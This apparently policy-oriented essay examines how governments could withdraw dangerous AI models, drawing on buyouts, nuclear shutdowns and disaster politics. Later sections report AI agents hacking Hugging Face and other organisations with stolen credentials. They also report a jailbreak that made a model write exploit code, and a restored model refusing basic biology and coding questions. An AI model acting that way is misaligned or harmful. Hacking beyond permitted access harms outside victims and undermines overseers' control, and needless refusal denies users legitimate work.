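Companies and investors disagree about how long AI chips last. Companies spread the cost of equipment over its expected life, so assuming a longer life makes their yearly profits look higher. A $1 billion batch of chips costs $167 million a year over six years but $333 million over three. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued that AI chips stay competitive for only two or three years. He estimated that large technology companies would understate their equipment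 costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers assume four to six years and that chips from 2020 were still heavily used. In 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five because AI was changing so fast, while Meta lengthened the assumed life of its servers to five and a half years.

Both sides may be partly right, because a chip can work for six years but no longer be worth the electricity it uses after three. Old chips bring in more rent when new ones are scarce. If Burry is right, owners would lose less from a withdrawal than their accounts suggest, since much of the recorded value has already gone. Their lenders would face more risk, because the chips securing the loans would be worth less than the lenders thought.

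### Slow rules and sudden orders

The fossil-fuel industry mostly fought treaties, taxes and standards that took years to negotiate and enforce. That gave it time to spread doubt, change the wording of laws and help elect its allies. AI developers already lobby heavily and pay for election campaigns, so this history is a good guide to how they would respond to a proposed law on withdrawing models.

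The fossil-fuel case is a poor guide to an order to withdraw an AI model that takes effect the same day. Most of the industry's methods take months and work by keeping things as they are. Once a model is off, delay helps the government, and the developer has to persuade someone to turn it back on.

Oil companies did face one fairly sudden order. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing a huge oil spill. The American government halted work on 33 deepwater rigs in late May. A company that supplied ships to the rigs sued, and a judge blocked the order within four weeks. The government issued another in July and lifted it in October. Despite the ruling, little deepwater drilling took place in the meantime. Drivers hardly noticed, because the halt applied to new drilling and existing wells kept producing oil. An order to switch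 off every leading AI model would stop a service that people already use.

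## Can opposition to withdrawal be bought out?

Governments can sometimes pay the people who would lose from a reform to accept it, as Germany did with its coal companies. *Mass Attitudes Towards Public Buyouts of Vested Interest Groups* (Arel-Bundock and Pelc, 2021) calls this a public buyout, in which the government fully compensates a group for agreeing to a change it would otherwise block. A government could try this when withdrawing a dangerous AI model, but it would have many groups to pay and little time to bargain.

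### How a payment can leave everyone better off

Suppose again that withdrawing a model would cost its developer and customers 40, and that leaving it on carries a 10% chance of a disaster with a loss of 1,000. Withdrawal is then worth 100 to the public on average. If taxpayers pay the developer and customers 40, those groups are no worse off, and the public still gains 60 on average.

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. They call it a Kaldor–Hicks improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if they never do. Withdrawing this model is already a Kaldor–Hicks improvement, and the payment makes it a Pareto improvement too. John Hicks complained in 1939 that reformers had usually not compensated the losers, so that progress had "accumulated a roll of victims".

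Arel-Bundock and Pelc expect a government to borrow the money for a buyout and repay it from what the reform saves. Closing coal plants, for example, reduces the cost of treating lung disease. Withdrawing an AI model may prevent a disaster, but this brings in no money to repay a loan. The government could instead charge rival developers, who would gain the withdrawn model's customers.

### Why the bargain often fails

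The losers know their own losses better than the government does and have reason to exaggerate them. If the developer and customers in the example claim losses of 90, taxpayers overpay but still gain. If they claim 110, the government may refuse a deal that would have helped everybody.

People who are promised compensation may also doubt that they will receive it. A government needs their consent only until the reform takes effect, and then it can save money by paying less than it promised. According to Arel-Bundock and Pelc, American and European programmes for workers hurt by foreign competition are often underfunded.

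Compensation can also encourage risky investments. Suppose a developer could spend $100 million putting a model into hospitals. It would earn $120 million if the model stayed in use, but there is a 20% chance that the government will withdraw it before it earns anything. Without compensation, the developer expects

0.8 × $120 million = $96 million

and doesn't invest. If the government promises to make up lost earnings, the developer gets $120 million either way and goes ahead. This is moral hazard, and it leaves the public with both the danger and the bill.

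Many people also dislike rewarding companies for doing harm. Arel-Bundock and Pelc surveyed Americans about an $80 billion buyout of coal power, payments to companies that profit from complicated tax forms, and amnesties for dictators in civil wars. Majorities supported all three, though the majority was clear only for coal. People preferred paying workers to paying companies. When the survey raised the worry that other groups might hold out for money too, support fell for the coal buyout but not for the others. Moral objections may therefore be a smaller obstacle than governments fear, but the respondents had not heard a campaign against the payments.

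### What governments have paid for

In *Dealing with Losers* (2014), the law professor Michael Trebilcock describes three main ways governments can soften a reform's losses. They can pay compensation, exempt people who already have what the reform bans (grandfathering), or phase the reform in slowly. The cases below all involved payments, but they differ in how much delay they allowed and whether the payment won consent.

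| Case | Main payments | Time allowed | What the money achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| British slavery, 1833 | £20 million to slave owners | Up to six years | Helped get the law through Parliament |
| US tobacco quotas, 2004 | $9.6 billion to quota owners and growers | None, but payments lasted ten years | Bought consent |
| Australian guns, 1996 | A$304 million to gun owners | A 12-month amnesty | Helped carry out a decision already made |
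| German lignite, 2020 | Up to €4.35 billion to two operators and €40 billion for coal regions | Until 2030 or 2038 | Bought consent |
| German nuclear power, 2021 | €2.4 billion to four companies | None for eight reactors, about a decade for nine | Ended lawsuits over a decision already made |

Britain's payment to slave owners is the clearest case of buying consent and the hardest to defend morally. The sum was almost 40% of the national budget, according to an excerpt in Policy Options from Trebilcock's book. Many plantation owners were aristocrats with influence in the House of Lords. William Wilberforce and many other abolitionists accepted both the payment and a gradual end to slavery because they thought the law would fail otherwise.

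The law freed more than 800,000 people but gave them no money (Anson and Bennett 2022, *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835-43*). Most still had to work without pay for several years as "apprentices" (Full Fact, *This is what we know about the government loan*). Parliament had compensated the people who did the harm, partly through their victims' unpaid labour. *Compensating Regulatory Losers* (Aagaard 2025) makes a similar criticism of much of the scholarship on compensation, which counts what new rules cost the people who must obey them but ignores the injuries people suffered before those rules existed.

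The American tobacco buyout ended a farm programme that dated from the 1930s. Quota owners had the right to sell a set amount of tobacco at a supported price, and many rented that right to growers. About 416,000 owners received $7 for each pound of quota and about 57,000 growers received $3 a pound, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tobacco Quota Buyout Proposals in the 108th Congress*. Cigarette companies paid for the buyout, at about five cents a pack.

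Owners had good reason to accept. In Kentucky, quota sold for only $1.75 to $2.58 a pound between 1999 and 2001, because buyers expected it to become worthless within about five years. Congress paid the $7 in ten yearly instalments, which at 5% interest were worth about $5.40 at the start, more than twice the market price. Many recipients sold their future payments to financial institutions for cash (Brown 2013, *The End of the Tobacco Transition Payment Program*). This must have made the promise easier to believe, since they no longer had to trust the government for ten years.

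Dohlman, Foreman and Da Pra (2009) found in *The Post-Buyout Experience* that the number of tobacco farms fell by more than half within a year of the buyout. But prices also fell by about 20%, which helped exports, and the remaining farms grew larger. Congress had paid to end a price support, not to take a dangerous product off the market. Health groups and Philip Morris had wanted the same law to let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco, but opponents in the House kept that provision out. Congress granted the power in 2009. The buyout may have helped by leaving fewer growers to object, though Democrats had also won control of Congress and the presidency by then.

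Australia's governments agreed to ban several kinds of rapid-firing gun on 10 May 1996, twelve days after a mass shooting at Port Arthur. The agreement included compensation, but payments began only in October. Owners handed in about 640,000 guns for an average of roughly A$475 each, and most were satisfied with the amount, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997). The money did more to get people to comply than to get the ban passed. It also attracted claims nobody had planned for, including A$460,000 for 22 aircraft cannon, which were already illegal. The Parliament of Australia's *National Firearms Amnesty 2017* cites an estimate of 1.5 million prohibited guns, which would mean owners kept more than half.

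A second Australian buyback, after the Bondi Beach attack of December 2025, has met more resistance. Only two of the eight states and territories had joined by 22 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *Australian capital joins gun buyback scheme* (2026). A shooters' group said, based on its own informal survey, that dealers in New South Wales had lost 70% to 80% of their business (Young Witness' *Firearm reform in focus as buybacks announced*). A payment for each surrendered gun doesn't replace a dealer's future sales. In September the state's opposition proposed halting the scheme (The Queenslander's *Gun debate fires up with reload on buyback pushback*, 2026).

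### Germany's two bargains

Germany negotiated its coal exit before ordering it. In 2019, a commission with members from industry, politics and wider society proposed ending coal power by 2038. Parliament then agreed to pay RWE €2.6 billion and LEAG up to €1.75 billion to close their plants that burned lignite, a soft brown coal. It also promised up to €40 billion for coal regions and almost €5 billion to help older workers retire early. Germany is the only case in the table where the government paid companies, workers and regions together.

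*Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2024) shows how hard it was to check the companies' losses. The European Commission doubted the calculations' assumption that the plants would have run for another 48 to 70 years without the law. It eventually concluded that RWE would lose more in profits than it received, according to DW's *EU approves Germany's payments for early coal exit* (2023). This suggests Germany didn't overpay, but the calculation depends on forecasts of electricity and carbon prices.

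Germany had a better way to deal with exaggerated claims from owners of hard-coal plants. From 2020 to 2026 the owners could bid in auctions for payment to close their plants, and from 2027 they would face closure without compensation. An owner who asked for too much might lose the auction and get nothing. The government didn't use auctions for lignite, partly because two companies owned 90% of the capacity. A government buying out leading AI models would face the same shortage of bidders, since only a handful of companies make them.

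The companies waited a long time for their money. RWE had received nothing by December 2023, almost three years after parliament approved its contract, although it had by then agreed to close its plants in 2030 rather than 2038. According to European Newsroom, LEAG will get €1.2 billion for costs such as restoring mines and supporting workers, regardless of when it stops burning coal, and up to €550 million more if certain conditions are met. Its plants will close between 2028 and 2038 (Clean Energy Wire).

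Germany ordered its nuclear plants to close in 2011, before it had agreed to compensate their owners. In 2016 its Constitutional Court upheld most of the law but ruled that the companies deserved compensation for some of their losses. In 2021 the government agreed to pay €2.4 billion, and the companies dropped their lawsuits. The Swedish company Vattenfall had sought more than €4 billion in international arbitration and accepted about €1.4 billion.

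The nuclear case is the more useful model for an AI emergency. The government didn't have to settle a price before closing the first reactors, because the courts could decide later what it owed. AI developers might fight a withdrawal order less hard if they trusted the courts to award them fair compensation. But officials who expected a large bill might hesitate to issue the order.

### Who would want paying?

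| Group | What it might accept | What money may not solve |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream businesses | The cost of switching, with help testing a substitute | There may be no substitute if a whole class of models goes |
| Localities | Several years of lost tax revenue, falling gradually | They still need another source of income |
| Workers | Most of their wages while they find other work | Some developers' staff own shares worth far more than their wages |
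| Lenders | Later repayment, or a guarantee of part of the loan | Voters may see a guarantee as a bailout |
| Developers | Lost profit, and a clear test for bringing the model back | They may lose their lead over rivals |

These terms are guesses based on what each group would lose. Some have precedents. The Canadian province of Alberta, for example, used its carbon tax to top up the incomes of laid-off coal workers to 75% of their previous pay. Money would do less for users attached to a particular model, like those who campaigned to keep GPT-4o.

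If a government paid only the developer, everyone else would have as much reason to object as before. Suppose it gave a developer $2 billion for lost profit, while 20,000 businesses lost $500,000 each, or $10 billion in total, in switching costs and customers. Most of those businesses would be too small to lobby alone, but they could lobby through trade associations, and any hospitals among them would get a minister's attention. Congress left a similar gap in the tobacco buyout when it dropped $134 million in grants that the Senate had wanted for tobacco-growing states.

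Paying the developer could still be worthwhile, because it has the best evidence about the danger and would have less reason to hide it if it expected to lose nothing from a withdrawal. But it might exaggerate the danger of an unprofitable model to collect the money. Partial compensation would be a sensible compromise, with a higher share for developers that report a problem before anyone else finds it.

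Ramzanali's plan and the Casar–Waters resolution take the opposite approach, helping workers but not AI companies, though both address a market collapse rather than the withdrawal of a dangerous model. A government that applied the same principle to a withdrawal would pay the people the public most wants to help, but the developer would still have strong reasons to oppose the withdrawal.

### The size of the bill

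The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion. The largest sum in the table of buyouts is the €40 billion that Germany is spending on its coal regions over almost two decades, worth about $43 billion at the late-2023 exchange rate. At that rate of revenue, OpenAI would take in more than this in a year. The tobacco buyout, the largest payment in dollars to private owners, equals about ten weeks of OpenAI's revenue.

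A developer that withdraws a model loses less than the model's revenue, since it saves the cost of running it and may have others to sell. But shareholders would also count the profits they had expected in later years. If a permanent withdrawal halved OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, full compensation would cost $426 billion, which is about 44 times as much as the tobacco buyout and more than any government is likely to pay one company.

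A short halt would be much cheaper. Two weeks without sales would cost OpenAI about $1.9 billion in revenue, less than Germany agreed to pay RWE. Compensating even the largest developers for a suspension is therefore realistic, provided that most customers come back.

### Arrangements made before an emergency

Exemptions and delays, two of Trebilcock's three ways to soften losses, are nearly useless in an emergency because they would leave the dangerous model running. Only the third, money, would help, but officials couldn't negotiate payments with thousands of businesses in a few hours, so they would need to have settled the terms beforehand.

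Contracts are the easiest place to start. A developer's contract could allow it to suspend a model for safety reasons without breaching the contract, and set the refund for each day of suspension. Customers would know what they were owed, and the developer wouldn't have to fear thousands of lawsuits. If the refund covers only part of a customer's loss, the customer still has a reason to keep a backup, so there is little moral hazard. Too generous a refund would give the developer another reason to keep the model on.

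Customers could also buy insurance. If a business had a 2% chance each year of losing $1 million in a withdrawal, the premium would have to be at least

0.02 × $1 million = $20,000.

Insuring against withdrawal is difficult because every customer would claim at once. An insurer with 10,000 such customers would collect $200 million a year and owe $10 billion after a single withdrawal. It would need help from other insurers or the government, and it might become a powerful new opponent of withdrawal. Insurance could also make customers careless, but an insurer could refuse to cover businesses that hadn't tested a substitute.

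With escrow, a developer would deposit money with an independent third party, which would pay customers as soon as the model went offline. The promise of compensation would be more believable because the money would already be set aside. But a developer that lost its deposit whenever it withdrew a model would have a reason to ignore early signs of danger. The agreement could reduce this problem by returning part of the deposit if the developer withdrew the model promptly and voluntarily.

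Workers and localities don't usually have contracts with a developer, so they would need a public transition fund. A 1% levy on $50 billion of annual revenue would raise $500 million a year. Payments from the fund should fall over time, because a county could otherwise rely on them instead of reducing its dependence on data centres. Legislators would also have to leave the money unspent until an emergency, which American states failed to do with much of their tobacco settlement.

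## Do disasters break protective coalitions or strengthen them?

Legislators seldom set money aside for an accident that hasn't happened yet. People who want to restrain an industry often expect a disaster to change that, and Christiano's "warning shot" applies the same idea to AI. Disasters sometimes defeat an industry's defenders. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, Germany closed all its reactors, but France kept 56 of its 58.

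### Why some disasters change policy

*After Disaster* (1997), by the political scientist Thomas Birkland, defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals that worse harm is possible, and affects a particular place or group. Officials and the public must also learn of it at almost the same time. This matters because an industry usually knows about its own problems first and can settle them quietly with its regulators. When everybody hears about an oil spill on the same evening, the industry loses that advantage, and critics whom officials had ignored can find new supporters. The industry usually argues that the event was a freak accident, or that existing rules can deal with it.

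Birkland compared American oil spills, earthquakes, hurricanes and nuclear accidents. Congress had argued for well over a decade about who should pay for oil spills before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. It passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 had a less clear result, because people disagreed about how much harm it had done and both sides were already well organised. Few experts campaigned about hurricanes the way others pressed for earthquake-proof buildings, so after a hurricane Congress mostly discussed relief.

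John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that attention leads to policy change only when officials recognise a problem, somebody has a workable solution ready, and politicians have a reason to act, such as a change in the public mood or a new government. He called the short period when all of these coincide a policy window. The solution is usually older than the disaster, and its supporters have been waiting for a problem to attach it to.

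From this work one can draw a rough list of what decides the outcome:

- whether people agree on who was to blame
- whether the victims are visible
- whether an alternative is ready
- how well organised the opponents of change are

A good alternative helps twice, since it also reduces what the opponents would lose.

### One accident, several answers

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The cooling systems failed, three reactors melted down, and more than 150,000 people left their homes. Governments around the world then had to decide what to do about their own reactors. They were all responding to the same accident, so it can't explain why their decisions differed.

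| | Germany | Japan | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame | An accident abroad, which many Germans saw as proof that a careful country could fail | The operator and its regulators, according to a parliamentary commission | An accident abroad |
| Visible victims | None at home | More than 150,000 displaced people | None at home |
| Alternative to nuclear power | Coal, gas, imports and growing wind and solar power | Imported fuel, at high cost | Nothing that could quickly replace about three-quarters of the electricity supply |
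| Opponents of closure | Four utilities, which had already lost this fight once | Utilities, host towns and the Liberal Democratic Party | EDF, a mostly state-owned utility, and its unions |
| Result | Last reactors closed in 2023 | All reactors stopped by May 2012, and 14 had restarted by the end of 2024 | Extra safety equipment |

Germany already had a solution ready, in Kingdon's sense, because a centre-left government had passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002. Chancellor Angela Merkel's coalition had extended the reactors' lives in late 2010. Merkel suspended the extension three days after the tsunami and had the oldest reactors shut down soon afterwards. Within two weeks her party lost Baden-Württemberg, a state it had governed for almost 58 years, to a coalition led by the Greens. That summer parliament voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022. The original law would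 have ended nuclear power at about the same time, so Fukushima mainly undid an extension less than six months old.

Japan went back to nuclear power after Fukushima, even though blame was clearest and the victims most visible there. It had little domestic fuel and no power lines to other countries, and replacing the reactors' output cost more than ¥3 trillion a year in extra fuel imports. The government that proposed to end nuclear power by the 2030s lost the December 2012 election to the Liberal Democrats, who had built up the industry. Restarts began in earnest in 2015, under stricter rules and a new regulator.

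Most other countries continued with nuclear power after Fukushima. The United States approved two new reactors in February 2012, and China stopped approving new ones for about a year and a half before resuming a huge building programme. Whether a country had a good alternative to nuclear power seems to explain more of this pattern than the disaster's victims do. But Germany had both a good alternative and weak opposition to closing its reactors, and we can't tell from a handful of countries which mattered more.

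Japan's shutdown is also a useful precedent for withdrawal. Its 54 reactors went offline without an order to close them all. Each had to stop for inspection about every 13 months, and by custom the operator needed the agreement of local leaders to restart it. After the accident, local leaders withheld that agreement, so reactors stayed offline after their inspections. Supporters of nuclear power then had to win agreement for each plant separately. An AI law could similarly require a developer to get approval before restoring a model, whatever its reason for taking the model offline.

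### The break-in at Hugging Face

AI's nearest equivalent so far is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials in the break-in, according to *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026). After OpenAI revealed it, Anthropic said that its models had hacked three other organisations, and Meta made its own disclosure. Independent researchers linked OpenAI's agents to a May attack on RubyGems, a software registry, and there were reports of attempted hacks of two American government bodies, according to *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (Dickinson Wright, 2026).

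The break-in was sudden and suggested that worse could follow, but it only partly met Birkland's condition that everyone learn of an event at the same time. Developers often disclosed later incidents weeks or months after they happened, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. So the companies kept some control over what the public learned and when.

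OpenAI admitted that its agents had carried out the break-in, but legal blame was much harder to establish. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that American hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. Nobody has shown that OpenAI designed its models to attack other companies. Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker that a tiger's owner is responsible for failing to lock its cage, even if he never meant it to hurt anyone. Nelson wasn't sure the comparison fitted. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a debate over whether to use the existing hacking law, the powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a new statute.

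Developers can also shift blame to customers by contract. The law firm Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider has changed its terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such terms bind only the customers who accept them, not outsiders whose systems an agent attacks, but they could leave customers paying for much of the harm.

The victims were the weakest part of the case for restraint. Most voters had probably never heard of Hugging Face, a technology company, and its losses were less striking on television than an oil-covered coastline or an evacuated town.

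### Pressure for restraint

Some of the pressure came from inside the industry. Employees of AI companies signed a letter in favour of restraint, and on 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic promised embedded evaluators, and Amodei also wanted companies to coordinate on how fast to advance and countries to cooperate. Having evaluators present would not in itself slow development, and the other two proposals depended on rival companies and governments.

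A slowdown, like the ban on new training runs that Barnett describes, would not take any existing model away from customers, so Amodei was asking much less of them than an official would by switching off a model.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. It could make companies that build or run AI agents civilly and criminally liable when those agents hack somebody. The bill responds directly to the problem of blame, but Congress had not passed it by early December. Nextgov/FCW's *Cyber Defense* lists AI safety bills among Congress's unfinished business.

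States moved faster. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November California published recommendations for AI safety legislation to fill what it called a federal "gap". The recommendations included safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies. Depending on how the legislature writes it, an emergency power could let the state withdraw a model.

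Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October, and Texas followed on 23 October, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). These cases are mainly about whether OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety, so the states might have sued without the break-in. But California's attorney general has cited the break-in in a lawsuit, which shows how an incident can strengthen an existing complaint.

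### What the White House did

President Trump had chosen a voluntary approach before the break-in. His executive order of June 2026 invited developers to let the government test advanced models before release, and ruled out using this arrangement to create a licensing system, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Order Creates Voluntary AI Framework for Developers*. The table shows federal policy from that order onward.

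| Date in 2026 | Federal action | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| June | Order on testing models before release | Voluntary |
| 29 September | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary |
| 9 October | Demand that developers disclose incidents at once and repair the harm | A threat of unspecified consequences |
| 16 October | Ten practices for handling incidents during training and testing | Voluntary |
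| 12 November | Guidance on liability after cyberattacks | A recommendation to agencies |
| 3 December | Justice Department memo on companies' use of AI | Explains how prosecutors will apply existing law |

On the day of the accord, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. Vice President Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, promising internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Trump called it morally binding.

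The promises became more specific on 3 December, when the companies met the President's AI task force. They agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December, and to adopt minimum controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They would also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January. The deadlines make it easier to check whether the companies keep their promises. But the government announced no penalty for missing them, and an auditor who finds a dangerous model can't order its withdrawal.

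The accord may still gain some legal weight. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Justice Department cited it in the December memo to explain what internal controls it expects of companies. A company that ignored its own promises might find it harder to persuade a prosecutor that it had been careful. The department also said that it would not be a "general regulator" of AI. Its AI task force, created in October, can ask prosecutors to notify it before they open an investigation or bring charges. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* adds that the task force will advise on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation". Central control could make prosecutions more consistent, or it could give political appointees a chance to stop one.

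### Whom the November guidance protects

News reports differ on the 12 November guidance. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* presents it as sparing AI companies whose models carry out attacks. If so, it would benefit developers considerably. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk, relaying a Bloomberg report, describes it as an incentive for AI companies to report incidents and a retreat from October's threats.

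The government's own wording points instead to companies that suffer an attack, such as a bank whose defences were adequate until AI agents overwhelmed them. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* quotes a passage about "organizations that only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, supports this reading. It reports that the task force asked agencies to give at least 12 months of flexibility to companies that voluntarily report weaknesses and incidents in good faith, and to protect operators of critical infrastructure from punitive action.

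The guidance is poor evidence that Washington has excused developers. It is a request for regulators to hold back, and it doesn't stop a victim from suing the company whose agent broke in. A developer might benefit if someone attacked its own systems, or if an agency read "companies that report incidents" as including the company that caused one. The guidance could even strengthen the case for withdrawal, because a bank that no longer fears a fine is more likely to say that a model attacked it.

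### Five months is a short time

By early December, the break-in had changed Washington's requests to developers but had barely changed its power to compel them. This is some evidence that an alarming incident without obvious human victims won't quickly produce a binding federal law when the president opposes one. A law could still pass later. Congress took 17 months to pass one after the Exxon Valdez spill, and the Congress elected in November, with Democrats in control of both houses, will not sit until January. The President's task force adopted its charter on 15 October and then had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Ekonomist's *ABD'de bankalar ve enerji şirketlerine "yapay zeka saldırısını bildir" çağrısı*, so its report is due around 12 February 2027. On Kingdon's account, the public may have lost interest by then.

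The break-in is a weaker test of how hard people would fight to keep a dangerous model. OpenAI said an internal research model was mainly responsible, so there were no customers to protest when it went offline. Developers also paused some of their work without being ordered to, which removed one reason to legislate. The United States president was also openly committed to the industry. Another government, with a proposal already drafted and an election two weeks away, might have acted as Germany did.

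### How the largest companies can gain

A frightened government wants a remedy quickly, and the companies that caused the problem often have one ready. Large developers already had safety teams and agreements with outside evaluators, and the accord calls for more of both. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the head of the President's task force, may go further and let industry leaders set up a body to write their own safety and security standards.

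Self-regulation sometimes works. After Three Mile Island, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades every plant. Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that the utilities took it seriously because another accident at any plant could have ended nuclear power for all of them. The institute was also backed by a government regulator that could close plants. In 1987 the regulator closed Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where inspectors found operators asleep at the controls. Four decades later the industry still exists and has a much better safety record, so the institute protected both the companies and the public.

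AI developers have some of the same motive, since one company's disaster could bring restrictions on them all. But unlike most utilities of that period, they compete for the same customers, so a developer may gain when a rival has to stop. They also have no equivalent of the regulator that closed Peach Bottom.

New rules can favour large companies even when nobody intends it. If auditors and an internal team cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.04% of OpenAI's annualised revenue of $50 billion, but 20% of revenue for a start-up that takes in $100 million. The accord doesn't bind start-ups, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. A law could exempt small developers or charge them less. If it didn't, some would close or sell to a larger company, leaving fewer substitutes for a withdrawn model.

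The industry's defenders can answer almost any incident by pointing to rivalry with China. They argue that a country that slows down will fall behind a competitor that doesn't. Trump used this argument in September, after the break-in and the disclosures that followed, when he defended his hands-off policy and dismissed warnings of catastrophe (Johnson, 2026, *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*). A disaster can make the argument more persuasive. If American agents can break into companies by accident, Chinese agents could presumably do it on purpose, and the United States would want the best defences.

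This is a serious objection to a long halt that covers only American developers, particularly while nobody can verify what Chinese developers are doing. An agreement between the two countries could weaken it, and iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reports that Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, have agreed that AI needs safety measures. The objection is much weaker against withdrawing one faulty model for a few weeks, because other American developers would carry on, and a model that attacks American companies gives the US little advantage over China.

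## Would these interests block an emergency withdrawal?

The American government forced two leading American models offline in June 2026, despite its rivalry with China. Anthropic disabled them within hours of receiving the order. The government had already told the Pentagon to stop using Claude, and that withdrawal took about seven months. Later in the year, developers paused some of their own work, and OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release. These cases are the closest there is to a test of whether interested parties can keep an AI system running, but none involved a misaligned system that millions of people depended on.

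### Fable 5 goes offline after three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

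On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Amazon supplied the evidence that led to the withdrawal, even though it stood to lose by it. It had been Anthropic's primary investor, according to SoylentNews' *Claude AI to process secret government data through new Palantir deal*. News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (2026) relays press reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the concern to the Treasury Secretary himself. Amazon does also develop competing models, and it may not have expected such a drastic response.

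Anthropic obeyed the order. According to TechCentral's *US scored 'own goal' with ban on top Anthropic model*, the company argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to cut off a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Hundreds of millions may have had access to Fable 5, but few can have come to rely on it in three days.

On Sunday 14 June, another group of objectors, cybersecurity specialists led by Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that it soon had 126 signatures. The signatories argued that the jailbreak only helped people check code for flaws, which defenders need to do, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi could do the same. Some of them worked for Nvidia and Adobe, according to NDTV's *Cyber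 Leaders Urge Trump Administration To Ease Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*. They wanted a useful tool back, but they also knew the subject, and they mainly argued that the danger was small.

On 23 June Legion, an Anthropic customer that builds software for litigation lawyers, sued the US government over the export curbs. Some of its programmers are Canadians working from Canada. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion claimed "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm. That claim is hard to take literally, because Legion had used Fable 5 for only three days and its competitors had lost the model too. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, were still available, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* pointed out to businesses that needed a replacement.

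On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic had also offered the government expanded early access to future models. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users then complained that Fable 5 refused basic biology questions and restricted ordinary coding. The letter and the lawsuit may have made officials act sooner, but Fable 5 came back more restricted than before.

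The order may have prevented little harm. Every model Anthropic tested, including several older and weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the open letter's signatories had made a similar argument.

### Seven months to remove Claude from the Pentagon

The Pentagon's removal of Claude began with a contract dispute, not the discovery of a new danger in the model. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology and gave them six months to phase it out, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Bans Federal Agencies From Using Anthropic’s AI*. A memo of 6 March gave military commanders 180 days to remove it, ending on 2 September. Commanders could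 seek exemptions only for critical work that had no alternative, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

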